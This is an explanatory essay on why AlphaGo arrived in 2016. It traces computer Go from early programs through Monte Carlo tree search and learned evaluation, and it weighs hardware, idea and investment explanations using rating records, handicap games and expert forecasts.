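# Why AlphaGo arrived in 2016 rather than earlier

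## Computer Go before AlphaGo and three explanations for the wait

AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional player in an even game on the full-sized board, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AlphaGo's search method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), dates from 2006. Within a few years, programs that used it played Go as well as strong amateurs, but they stayed below professional level until AlphaGo. The missing ingredient might have been fast enough computers, the idea of combining search with a judgement of positions learned from data, or an organisation willing to pay for a large project.

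### The game and its ranks

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid. The standard grid has 19 by 19 lines, and 9 by 9 is a common size for study and testing programs. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures its stones and removes them from the board. Each player tries to gain territory, which is the empty intersections that player securely controls. The game ends when both players pass, and each then scores one point for every intersection of territory and every captured stone. White also gets a few bonus points, the komi, because Black moves first.

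When two players differ in strength, the weaker one can take Black and put several handicap stones on the board before play starts. Amateur ranks are based on these handicaps, so the difference between two amateurs' ranks is the number of stones that makes their game fair. Amateurs rise through the kyu ranks, which count down as they improve, and then through the dan ranks, which count up. Professionals have a separate dan scale. KGS, an online Go server, gives amateur-style ranks to both people and programs.

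Researchers also use Elo ratings, where the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. A gap of 230 points, roughly one amateur dan rank on KGS, means the stronger player wins about 79% of games.

### Why chess methods failed

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of moves and replies down to some depth. It scores the positions where it stops with an evaluation function, a formula that experts write by hand or programmers fit to data. Then it works back up the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move. This method is called minimax search, and a refinement called alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot change the result. Programs of this type overtook the best humans at chess, checkers and Othello.

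The obvious difficulty in Go is the number of possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimates about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, against 35 and 80 for chess. That gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves for Go and 10^123 for chess. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012) uses averages of about 200 moves per position and 300 turns, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but exhaustive search is infeasible on either estimate.

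But exhaustive search is impractical in chess too. Chess programs can stop early and evaluate the position they have reached, since simply adding up the pieces gives a decent estimate of who is ahead. Go has no such simple measure, because a lead in territory often comes with a worse strategic position, and a stone from the opening can affect the outcome hundreds of moves later. The best evaluation formulas programmers had found judged positions at beginner level, according to Gelly and colleagues.

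The small board helps to separate the two difficulties. Coulom points out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that 9 by 9 Go has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per turn. Chess techniques still failed to produce a player stronger than experienced humans. One reason he gives is that a chess program can stop its search at a quiet position, with no captures pending, whereas most Go positions stay unsettled even when nobody can capture anything. So a machine fast enough to search full-sized Go the way programs search chess would still have needed a way to tell who was winning.

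### Monte Carlo tree search

Random games turned out to be a usable substitute for an evaluation function. The program plays many games, called rollouts, from a given position to the end with random or nearly random moves, then averages the scores. *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) described Gobble, the first Go program to use this method. Gobble used no knowledge of Go beyond the rules and played at about 25 kyu on the 9 by 9 board. That is a beginner's rank, but it was surprising that random games produced any sensible play.

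Ten years later, Bouzy and Helmstetter, in *Developments on Monte Carlo Go*, tried again with two programs, Olga and Oleg, that could play 7,000 to 10,000 random 9 by 9 games a second on a 2 GHz computer. They named the "ever-increasing power of computers" among their reasons for taking the approach seriously, but they also found that more computation brought diminishing returns. A version of Oleg that played 10,000 random games per move beat one that played 1,000 by an average of 12.7 points. Another tenfold increase, to 100,000, gained only 3.2 points.

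Part of the reason is statistical, since the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. The other part is a bias in random games that more computing power doesn't remove. Suppose a Black move makes a threat that White can parry with exactly one reply. A random White player usually misses that reply, so the Black move looks excellent however many random games the program plays.

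In 2006 Rémi Coulom dealt with this by combining the random games with a search tree. His program Crazy Stone stored the opening moves of its rollouts and sent more of the later rollouts through moves that had done well. Most of the simulations would then go through White's one good reply, and the estimate for Black's threat would fall. The same year, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, Kocsis and Szepesvári published UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), a rule for choosing which move to simulate next, and proved that a search using it eventually finds the best move.

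A single simulation in MCTS goes through four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program walks down the stored tree, and at each position takes the move with the highest score under a rule such as UCT.
2. Expansion: when it reaches the edge of the stored tree, it adds a new position.
3. Rollout: from there it plays fast, partly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
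4. Backup: it goes back along the path and updates the record of every move on it with one more visit and the result.

The program repeats this until its time runs out and then plays a move, in AlphaGo's case the one with the most visits.

Selection is the delicate step. If the program always follows the move with the best record so far, it may drop a good move after two unlucky rollouts. If it spreads its simulations evenly, it wastes most of them. Kocsis and Szepesvári took their answer from the mathematics of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to learn which is best while playing them. In a simple form, the rule is:

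score of move a = W(a) / N(a) + c × √( ln N / N(a) )

Here N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried move a, W(a) is the number of those won by the player to move, N is the total number of simulations from this position, and c is a constant. The fraction W(a) / N(a) is the move's average result. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when a move has been tried only a few times. In the original slot-machine formula, c = √2.

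Take a position with three candidate moves after 100 simulations:

| Move | Simulations | Wins | Average | Bonus (c = √2) | Score (c = √2) | Score (c = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Y | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| Z | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.36 | 0.67 |

With c = √2, the next simulation goes to Z, the move with the worst record, because ten tries are too few to rule it out. If Z then loses five times in a row, its score drops just below Y's, and Y gets the next simulation. With c = 0.4, the next simulation goes to X. If the program had to move now, it would play X, which has the most visits. Programmers found good values of c by trial and error. In MoGo, one of the strong programs of the period, the best value was zero, possibly because MoGo also shared statistics between related moves, which already kept all the estimates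 changing.

UCT is proven to find the best move eventually, but it can need too many simulations to do so in practice. In experiments on artificial game trees, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that the number of simulations needed grew roughly as b^(d/2), where b is the number of moves per position and d is the length of the game. If the same growth held for Go, 250 moves per position over 150 turns would need about 10^180 simulations. An MCTS program therefore depends on rollouts that are good enough to make good moves stand out early.

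Rollouts were hard to improve. Programmers steered them with hand-written patterns, or with patterns weighted to match expert players' choices. Gelly and colleagues explain that a rollout policy that played better Go could still make the whole program weaker, because it was less random and so repeated the same mistakes across simulated games. A more sophisticated policy was also slower, which left time for fewer rollouts.

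Early results were still promising. Coulom reported that Crazy Stone won the 9 by 9 gold medal at the 11th Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game programs. Against GNU Go, a program of the older knowledge-based kind, it won 25% of games with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. The margins of error were between four and five percentage points, so the improvement from one setting to the next is uncertain, but the rise from 4 minutes to 16 looks real. Coulom doubted that searching the whole board was reasonable at 19 by 19, but MCTS programs later reached strong amateur level at that size. Even so, seven years after the invention of MCTS, Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, judged programs to be "by far weaker than the best human players".

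### Learned evaluation

A program can learn from data how to judge moves and positions instead of relying on rollouts alone. A policy gives each legal move a probability, and a value function estimates who will win from a position. Either can be a simple rule, such as a weighted sum of board features, or a neural network, which is a large set of adjustable calculations that training tunes until their outputs fit a set of examples. Here, "learned evaluation" means any of these.

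A convolutional network is a type of neural network suited to images. It detects the same small patterns everywhere in the picture and stacks many layers, so that later layers respond to larger and more abstract shapes. A Go board works well as a 19 by 19 image. Inside MCTS, AlphaGo used a policy network to suggest moves and a value network to evaluate positions, alongside rollouts.

The training examples can come from human games or from self-play, meaning games that a program plays against itself or its earlier versions. Training on either takes a lot of arithmetic, most of it done on graphics processors (GPUs), chips originally made for drawing video games. Training compute is the computation used to build the networks, and playing compute is the computation the finished program uses to choose its moves. A program can need a lot of one and little of the other.

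### The two matches

DeepMind invited Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional who had won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015, to its London office, where AlphaGo beat him five games to none in a private match between 5 and 9 October 2015. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result publicly in *AlphaGo* on 27 January 2016, and the paper in *Nature* is dated 28 January. Programs had beaten professionals before, but only on the small board or with a handicap.

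The match against Lee Sedol opened in Seoul on 9 March 2016 and ended on 15 March. AlphaGo won 4–1, as the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) records, losing only the fourth game. The last game lasted 280 moves, and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, described it as close until the very end. Lee was a far stronger player than Fan Hui, so beating him was a higher threshold, and an explanation for the win over Fan in October 2015 may not account for the win over Lee in March 2016.

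### Hardware, idea or investment

Explaining the wait requires a counterfactual. A factor was the binding constraint if a program would have beaten a professional sooner had that factor arrived earlier and everything else stayed the same. A convenient test year is 2008, when MCTS was two years old and its basic papers were in print.

The hardware explanation is that computers were too slow. If this is right, the Go programmers of 2008 would have beaten a professional years before Fan Hui lost, given the machines of 2015 but only their own ideas and budgets. AlphaGo's design would also have failed in 2008 at any budget, because no machine on sale could have trained the networks in a reasonable time or run them fast enough during a game. We should also find that Go programs improved steadily as chips improved, and that AlphaGo drops below professional level on hardware from a few years earlier.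 AlphaGo did use a lot of hardware. The single-machine version ran on 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 GPUs, and the distributed version, which played Fan Hui, ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Silver and Hassabis wrote that the work required "a huge amount of compute power". But this doesn't show whether a version that used less hardware would have been enough.

According to the idea explanation, AlphaGo was delayed because researchers didn't know how to build it. A researcher given the AlphaGo paper in 2008 could have achieved the result early, using 2008 machines and an ordinary research grant. If so, earlier programs should have lacked the combination of search and strong learned evaluation, or had only a weak form of it. AlphaGo without its networks should play no better than its predecessors, and small teams should have caught up soon after publication without enormous computers. Silver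 and colleagues lean toward this explanation in the AlphaGo paper, where they describe earlier work as limited to shallow policies or to value functions that were weighted sums of features.

According to that description, earlier programs already used learned evaluation of some kind, which also exposes a weakness in the idea explanation. "The idea" could mean learning from data at all, using deep networks to do it, or the particular training procedure that made AlphaGo's networks good. If the broad idea had already been published, only a narrower one can have arrived late, and anyone who favours this explanation has to say which.

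The investment explanation is that the necessary methods and chips were available, but nobody paid to combine them. On this view, a company that had put a team of DeepMind's size and budget to work on Go in 2008, using the published methods and chips of that year, would have won before 2016. If so, the components should appear in the literature years before AlphaGo, suitable chips should have been on sale, and the earlier teams should have been small and short of money. Progress should also have jumped when a large team arrived, whereas steady advances in chips would have produced gradual improvement. Coulom's 2006 paper has one author and the AlphaGo paper has twenty, which fits this explanation, but a long author list is weak evidence about what the problem required.

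*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) gives the investment explanation some support. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, describes AlphaGo as existing methods combined "at a very large scale and with a lot of careful engineering". Hindsight may make this account seem stronger than it is, because some methods that look standard to students in 2026 were not yet standard in 2008, and it is much easier to know which ones to combine once somebody has done it.

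The three factors also affect one another. Money can partly substitute for better hardware, since a rich company can buy hundreds of chips when a university group can afford two. "Computers were too slow" may therefore mean that no sufficient machine existed, or only that no Go programmer could pay for one, and the second meaning is a version of the investment explanation. Hardware also limits which ideas researchers can test. Hsu (2020), in *AI and Play, Part 2*, a history for the Computer History Museum, credits GPUs and very large datasets with making deep learning practical by 2012. A researcher who had the right design in 2008 might not have been able to afford to test it. Sponsors are more likely to pay for a large project once a small prototype looks promising, so a late idea can also delay funding.

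There may also have been no single binding constraint. Suppose a professional-level program needed both the GPUs of 2012 and deep networks. Having only one of them in 2008 would not have been enough, so neither was the binding constraint on its own, even though both were necessary. The answer may also depend on the year. Slow chips could have made any attempt fail in 2008, while by 2013 the only thing missing could have been someone willing to pay for the work.

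## How strong Go programs were each year, and what forecasters expected

Steady improvement in Go programs would fit the hardware explanation, while a sudden jump would fit a new idea or a large investment. The two kinds of record of their strength are the ranks they earned on servers such as KGS and their results in handicap games against strong human players, though neither is reliable before about 2008.

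### The 1980s and 1990s

Early Go programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) plots estimates of their ranks from a Go wiki and from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go. Fotland warned that the data from before programs joined KGS is poor. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses the same estimates and concludes only that programs were better than human beginners by 1987.

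A prize in Taiwan provides firmer evidence of how strong programs were. From 1985 to 2000 the Ing Foundation sponsored a yearly computer tournament, and the winning program could then play three young players (in later years of the contest, trainee professionals of about amateur 6 dan). The foundation set a descending list of handicaps and paid a prize the first time a program won a majority of these games at each one. Nick Wedd, who ran a reference site on computer Go, lists the results in *Human-Computer Go Challenges*. A program called Goliath won the 17-stone prize in 1991. HandTalk won at 15 and 13 stones in 1995 and at 11 stones in 1997. Three programs tried for the nine-stone prize between 1998 and 2000 and lost all nine games. Grace puts the average progress at a bit under a stone per year, with long pauses and one sudden gain of four stones.

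But these results depended heavily on whether the opponent knew the program. Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu amateur who had spent many games looking for HandTalk's weaknesses, gave it 17 stones in 1998 and won. His game implies that HandTalk was weaker than 20 kyu, rather than about 6 kyu as the Ing result implies, though he played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the tournament one. In the same year Martin Müller, a 5 dan, gave The Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won. Wedd thinks that knowing the program helped opponents less from 2008, because MCTS programs play partly at random and may not repeat a blunder. So programs may have improved more between the 1990s and 2008 than the handicaps suggest.

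### From MCTS to 2015

KGS ranks are better evidence, since programs earned them in many games against many people. In a blog post reproduced in Leitl's *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (2012), the programmer Chris Ball lists Zen19, a version of the program Zen, at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. He calculated that only about 100 active tournament players in the United States were significantly stronger. Grace also found that Zen19 gained close to one dan per year.

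These ranks slightly overstate the programs' strength because they mostly come from fast games. Crazy Stone and a multi-computer version of Zen both reached 5 dan in 2011, though Crazy Stone fell back to 4 dan within days. In the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, the Go player yoyoma wrote that the programs typically lost about one stone of strength in slower games. Zen's developers likewise estimated it at 5 dan in fast games and 4 dan in longer ones.

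Handicap games against professionals provide a second measure. In *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* (2016), Wedd uses a simple rule to convert their results to amateur ranks. He counts a 1 dan professional as a 6⅓ dan amateur, adds a third of a rank for each further professional dan, and treats a handicap of n stones as worth n − ½ ranks. A 9 dan professional therefore counts as a 9 dan amateur, and an opponent who receives four stones needs to be about 9 − 3½ = 5½ dan for an even game. The last column of the table applies this rule to some of the programs' best results.

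| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Rank needed for an even game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1991 | Goliath | three young 5 dans | 17 stones | 12–13 kyu |
| Nov 1997 | HandTalk | three trainees, about 6 dan | 11 stones | 5–6 kyu |
| Aug 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan professional | 9 stones | 1 kyu |
| Dec 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan professional | 7 stones | 1 dan |
| Aug 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan professional | 5 stones | 3–4 dan |
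| Mar 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan professional | 4 stones | 5–6 dan |
| Mar 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan professional | 4 stones | 5–6 dan |
| Mar 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho, 9 dan professional | 4 stones | 5–6 dan |
| Oct 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2 dan professional | none | 6–7 dan |
| Mar 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, 9 dan professional | none | 9 dan |

Most of these results are single games, and the table leaves out the programs' losses. For example, Zen lost to Yoda at four stones at the same event where Crazy Stone beat him. Still, the results up to 2012 agree fairly well with the KGS ranks.

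After 2012 the handicap stopped falling. In March 2015 Cho beat Crazy Stone at three stones, and in November, a month after AlphaGo's then-secret match with Fan Hui, the 7 dan professional Lian Xiao beat DolBaram at four and five stones. Results without a handicap look similar. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan amateur, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015.

Researchers noticed the slowdown at the time. Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, who worked on the program Fuego at the University of Alberta, wrote in 2014 that programs had improved dramatically when Monte Carlo methods arrived but had progressed more slowly in the past few years (*AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, IEEE Spectrum). In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), an essay published the day before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage also saw a slowdown in programs' highest KGS rank.

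Then the programs' ranks began to rise again. Facebook's darkfmcts3 reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier, and in January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly held 7 dan. Brundage reports that both used neural networks. The renewed progress therefore began outside DeepMind, before anyone could have copied AlphaGo.

### Different machines in one series

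These results all reflect changes in both programs and computers. Wedd illustrates the range of hardware by comparing a 2014 event, where programs ran on two-core laptops, with AlphaGo's match in October 2015, where it used 1,202 CPUs. The laptop event was on the 9 by 9 board, which his graph excludes, but the full-sized board has examples almost as extreme. In August 2008, MoGo needed nine stones to beat Kim while running on a supercomputer with 800 four-core nodes. In September, The Many Faces of Go entered an American tournament on a two-core machine and won three of its five even games, against players of 3 to 5 kyu. In December, Crazy Stone won its seven-stone game on an eight-core PC. Its opponent was weaker than Kim, but its result and MoGo's imply about the same strength, although MoGo had 400 times as many cores.

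Most of Zen's improvement between 2009 and 2012 probably came from better software rather than faster hardware. In tests of several MCTS programs that Grace collected, doubling the computation added about 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. If processor power doubles every two years, faster chips add about 50 points a year. A KGS rank is about 230 points, so this is less than a quarter of Zen's yearly gain over that period. Zen also moved to bigger machines, from an eight-core Mac Pro in August 2009 to a 26-core cluster two years later. Those 1.7 doublings would add perhaps 170 points, but Zen's KGS rank rose by three dan in that time. This estimate is rough, because Elo points measured between programs may not convert directly into ranks earned against people.

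### The forecasts

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* included the suggestion, quoted in Wei's *Notch one more for computers*, that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. The same year, Darren Cook asked computer Go enthusiasts when a program would reach 1 dan and when one would beat the world champion. John Tromp, a researcher of about 1 dan strength, thought the answers too optimistic and bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the bet in December 2010 by beating The Many Faces of Go 4–0, but lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012. His forecast was remarkably close for one made 13 years ahead, but it concerned amateur level.

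Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, made the most detailed technical forecast. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) he predicted a program of world-champion strength within ten years, using the same brute-force search as Deep Blue. His argument had three steps:

- Pruning would keep the tree small. Alpha-beta pruning cuts the number of moves to consider at each turn to about its square root. Adding null-move pruning, which drops a line if a player would still be well ahead after skipping a turn, cuts it to about the fourth root. With 200 moves per turn, that leaves fewer than four, against about six for chess with alpha-beta alone. A machine as fast as Deep Blue could then look 12 moves ahead in Go.
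- Stored results would make evaluation affordable. To judge a position, the program has to know which groups of stones will survive, and more than ten such problems may be on the board at once. Since most fights stay local, Hsu wanted to solve each one once and reuse the answer across the tree. He thought this could bring the cost of judging a position down to between 1,000 and 1,000,000 searched positions.
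- Hardware would cover the rest. One modern chip could be over 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Hsu expected another factor of 100 from combining 480 such chips, and another 100 from ten years of progress in chip-making. The total is a million times Deep Blue's speed, or more than 100 trillion positions per second.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about eight and a half years later, so Hsu was right about the date, but he was wrong about the method. According to the *Wired* article excerpted in Infoproc's *The Mystery of Go* (2014), he expected that Monte Carlo techniques "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans, and AlphaGo's search is one of those techniques. A reply to his article, Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, had already called UCT the obvious direction. Hsu's forecast is weak support for the hardware explanation because he expected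 hardware to make a particular design work, and AlphaGo won with a different one.

In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and concluded that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. Brundage counts this as one year off. Simple arithmetic gives roughly the same result, since a program at 5 dan that gains one rank per year reaches 9 dan after four years. But programs stopped gaining a rank per year soon after the forecast, which came close because a later sudden gain roughly made up for the slow period. If Yamashita had made the same extrapolation in early 2015, he would probably have named a later date and been further off.

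After Crazy Stone beat Yoda with a four-stone handicap in March 2014, Alan Levinovitz of *Wired* asked the program's developer, Rémi Coulom, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom answered, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui without a handicap 19 months after the Yoda game. Levinovitz thought ten years might be too optimistic, and some Go players doubted it would ever happen. Also in 2014, Schaeffer found it plausible that a computer would soon beat the best players, although ten years earlier he hadn't expected to live to see it.

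Michael Bowling, whose team had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, was more optimistic. When Brundage asked him at a conference in early 2015 how long superhuman Go would take, Bowling said at most five years. He was right, though that range is wide. Brundage also relays Alex Champandard's report that experts at a meeting on game AI, about a year before the essay, generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another organisation could speed up progress. This forecast bears most directly on the investment explanation. But Brundage published both recollections after AlphaGo's win was public, when people are more likely to remember the predictions that came true.

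### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Silver and Hassabis wrote in their announcement that experts had expected a win over a top professional to take at least another ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, went further in January 2016, calling the result at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. But expert expectations are not the same as the trend in ratings. Brundage also knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion, and Coulom's "maybe ten years" was an off-the-cuff guess.

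Brundage estimated that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported ratings, and not obviously ahead at all after allowing for its extra hardware, data and staff. Yudkowsky later accepted, in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with earlier AI technology. He argued that it still broke the trend, because a smooth series of technical precursors didn't produce a smooth curve of playing strength.

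How early AlphaGo looks depends on which years define the trend. On Wedd's scale, the best other programs stood at about 5½ dan in March 2015, 1⅙ ranks below Fan Hui and 3½ below Lee Sedol. At Zen's old pace of one rank per year, a program would have matched Fan in the spring of 2016 and Lee in the autumn of 2018, so AlphaGo beat Fan about half a year early and Lee about two and a half years early. Programs' ranks on KGS rose more slowly after 2012, from 5 dan to a brief 7 dan in January 2016. At that pace, about half a rank per year, a program would have matched Fan in 2017 and Lee in 2022. Lee's defeat was a full decade early only if the pace is taken to be about a third of a rank per year. But extending the fast trend from March 2012 puts a program of Lee's strength in late 2015, which would make AlphaGo slightly late.

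The jump looks bigger in games between programs. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, which implies a lead of about 1,080 Elo points, or between four and five KGS ranks. This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the winning rate (99.6% would have meant 120 points less), and a lead over other programs doesn't necessarily carry over to games against people. Even so, a gap of that size is hard to reconcile with a trend of one rank per year.

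The argument resurfaced in an online discussion in 2025. One participant suggested that Go programs had gone instantly from being useless as training opponents to far outclassing any human. Another replied that Zen was already 5 dan in 2011, stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists, and that by 2014 it was probably useful even to people preparing for professional certification. The second also thought Lee Sedol would probably have beaten the AlphaGo of October 2015. Zen's rank matches the KGS record, but the rest is personal impression. If the reply is right, programs did not leap from childish play to mastery within a few months, as is popularly believed. There was still a jump, because the handicap record shows hardly any progress between 2012 and 2015.

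So at least some of the change in pace was real, but the curve doesn't show what caused it. Chips got faster throughout, while progress in Go stalled, sped up, slowed and sped up again. Wedd notes that extra processor power did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, because they had no good way to use it until UCT. This suggests that faster chips weren't the whole explanation, though the methods of 2015 might still have failed on the chips of 2008.

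Too many things changed around 2015 to attribute the faster progress to any one of them. By Wedd's account, programmers began to consider deep convolutional networks for Go in late 2014. Graphics cards came into wide use in Go programs, individuals could rent a thousand processors for a couple of hours, and large companies started to put serious resources into the game. Any of these could have sped up progress alone, or several could have done so only in combination. Hardware could also explain a sudden jump, since spending more money can partly substitute for faster chips. With so many possible causes, it is also hard to show that AlphaGo jumped ahead because so little money had gone into Go before.

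The public record also lacks DeepMind's internal results. Issawiki asks how many designs the company tried before AlphaGo, and how good the second-best one was. Outsiders first learned of the program's strength from a match against a professional. Even if earlier versions had spent a year improving through the amateur ranks in private, the public curve would show the same jump.

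## Earlier attempts to join learned evaluation to search

Researchers published work combining search with learned evaluation for backgammon in the 1990s and for Go in 2007, though their evaluations were much simpler than AlphaGo's networks. This contradicts the broadest version of the idea explanation, which is that nobody had thought of the combination before AlphaGo.

### Backgammon in the 1990s

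Backgammon players roll dice before every move, and the many possible rolls make deep search impractical. A program therefore has to judge positions well without looking far ahead. Gerald Tesauro of IBM obtained this judgement from a neural network that learned by self-play, as Tesauro (1995) describes in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. The network takes a position and estimates the result of the game. During training it chooses the moves for both sides, always picking the one that leads to the position with the best estimate. After each move, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to bring earlier estimates closer to the latest one:

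change in weights = α × (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) × [ ∇Y(t) + λ∇Y(t−1) + λ²∇Y(t−2) + … ]

Here Y(t) is the estimate at move t, and ∇Y(t) is the change in the weights that would raise that estimate fastest. The constant α sets the size of each step, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the difference between successive estimates corrects those from earlier moves. At the end of the game the real result replaces Y(t+1). This method is called temporal difference learning. The only outside information is who won, and over many games its effect spreads back from the final positions to the opening.

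A TD-Gammon network given only the raw board position reached a strong intermediate level at backgammon after 200,000 games. Tesauro then added hand-written features, such as the strength of a blockade, and a search two moves deep. This version lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

The next step was to add rollouts. Galperin (1994) had proposed them to improve a learned backgammon evaluation during play, using parallel supercomputers. Tesauro and Galperin (1996) tested the method in detail in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*. For each legal move, their program played thousands of games to the end, with a fixed "base player" choosing moves for both sides, and then took the move with the best average result. One base player, a simple network, lost 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon playing without lookahead. With rollouts, the same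 network played about even.

TD-Gammon's network was at least 100 times slower than the simple ones, too slow for full rollouts in real time, so Tesauro and Galperin cut the rollouts short. The program played 7 or 11 steps, and the network then scored the position reached. Each rollout took less time because it had fewer steps. The program also needed fewer rollouts for a reliable average, because the network's scores varied less than final results.

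Tesauro and Galperin graded the players by the average number of points they lost per move in about 800 test positions. TD-Gammon lost 0.0120 points without lookahead. With thorough seven-step rollouts it lost 0.0018 but took 65 seconds per move on 32 processors, while a quicker setting took 18 seconds and lost 0.0027. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best humans would lose 0.005 to 0.006. The comparison is biased in TD-Gammon's favor because the same network had produced the reference answers, but a smaller network also beat the human estimate.

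Silver and colleagues trace AlphaGo's use of its value network to truncated rollouts and cite this work. But the backgammon program did not grow a search tree. Its simulated players followed the same fixed policy throughout, whereas in MCTS the replies improve as results accumulate. Computing power also limited the program, because 32 supercomputer processors were barely enough for a network with 80 hidden units, the internal elements between input and output.

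### Self-taught networks for Go

Tesauro expected Go to be harder for this kind of learning, for several reasons:

- Dice force a self-playing program to visit varied positions. In a game without chance, it may keep to a narrow set of positions and learn a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself.
- In backgammon, a small change in the position usually makes a small change in the chance of winning. With perfect play, a position in a game without chance is simply won, lost or drawn, and one moved piece can change which.
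- A weighted sum of what stands on each point already plays backgammon better than a human beginner, so training has a good place to start. In Go, the value of a stone depends so much on the stones around it that such a sum might play worse than a beginner.

Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski reported some of the first results for learned evaluation in Go in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1994). They began by copying TD-Gammon's approach on the 9 by 9 board, and the resulting network needed 659,000 games of self-play to narrowly beat Wally, a weak free program.

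They then built facts about Go into the network by making it convolutional and having it treat a position with the colours swapped as the same problem from the other side. They also trained it to predict who would own each point at the end, which gives far more information per game than the final score alone. To replace the variety that dice provide, they had the network choose moves partly at random. With these changes, the network narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games of self-play, about 1/200 of the earlier number.

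Training against stronger opponents helped more than self-play. A network with fewer than 500 weights trained for about 2,000 games against Wally, until it began to learn Wally's quirks and play worse against other opponents. After another 1,000 games against the commercial program The Many Faces of Go, it could reliably beat that program set to a low playing level. It searched only one move ahead, scoring every position it could reach and picking the best. Schraudolph and colleagues found it better in the opening than in later fighting, which depends on exact calculation, and suggested combining networks with conventional methods. They had also verified that weights learned on the small board were a suitable starting point for training on the full board.

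Fredrik Dahl's Honte (1999) and Markus Enzenberger's NeuroGo (2003) continued this work with multi-layer networks that learned from self-play. Silver and colleagues rate the self-taught convolutional networks of this period, including NeuroGo, at weak kyu level on small boards. Go programmers were therefore treating the board as an image and training networks to evaluate it by self-play long before 2016, but they did not yet have MCTS, which could make good use of a mediocre evaluation.

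### Learned patterns in Crazy Stone

Within a year of MCTS, programmers were adding learned judgement to it. Coulom did this for his program Crazy Stone by learning which moves strong players prefer, a method he describes in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007). He treated each move as a team of features, such as its distance from the previous move or the pattern of stones around it. Each feature i has a strength γ(i), and a move's strength is the product of its features' strengths:

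probability of a move = (product of its γ values) / (sum of these products over all legal moves)

Suppose a move rescues a group that the opponent has just left with a single liberty (γ = 11.37). It is also two lines from the edge (1.49), close to the last two moves (2.84 and 3.08) and in an area that neither side controls yet (1.41). Its strength is the product of these five values, about 209, so the formula makes it about 209 times as likely as a move with a strength of 1.

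Coulom fitted the strengths to 652 games from KGS in about an hour of computer time. He called a program that simply played the most probable move "a terribly weak Go player", but the probabilities were useful inside a search. Crazy Stone used a few features that were quick to compute to choose moves in the rollouts, where speed matters most, and the full set to narrow the choice of moves in the tree. The narrowing technique, called progressive widening, starts with the most probable move alone and adds the others one at a time, at growing intervals. On Coulom's schedule, the second move enters after 40 simulations, the tenth after about 2,000 and the twentieth after about 60,000. A bad estimate can therefore delay a good move for a long time but never excludes it permanently.

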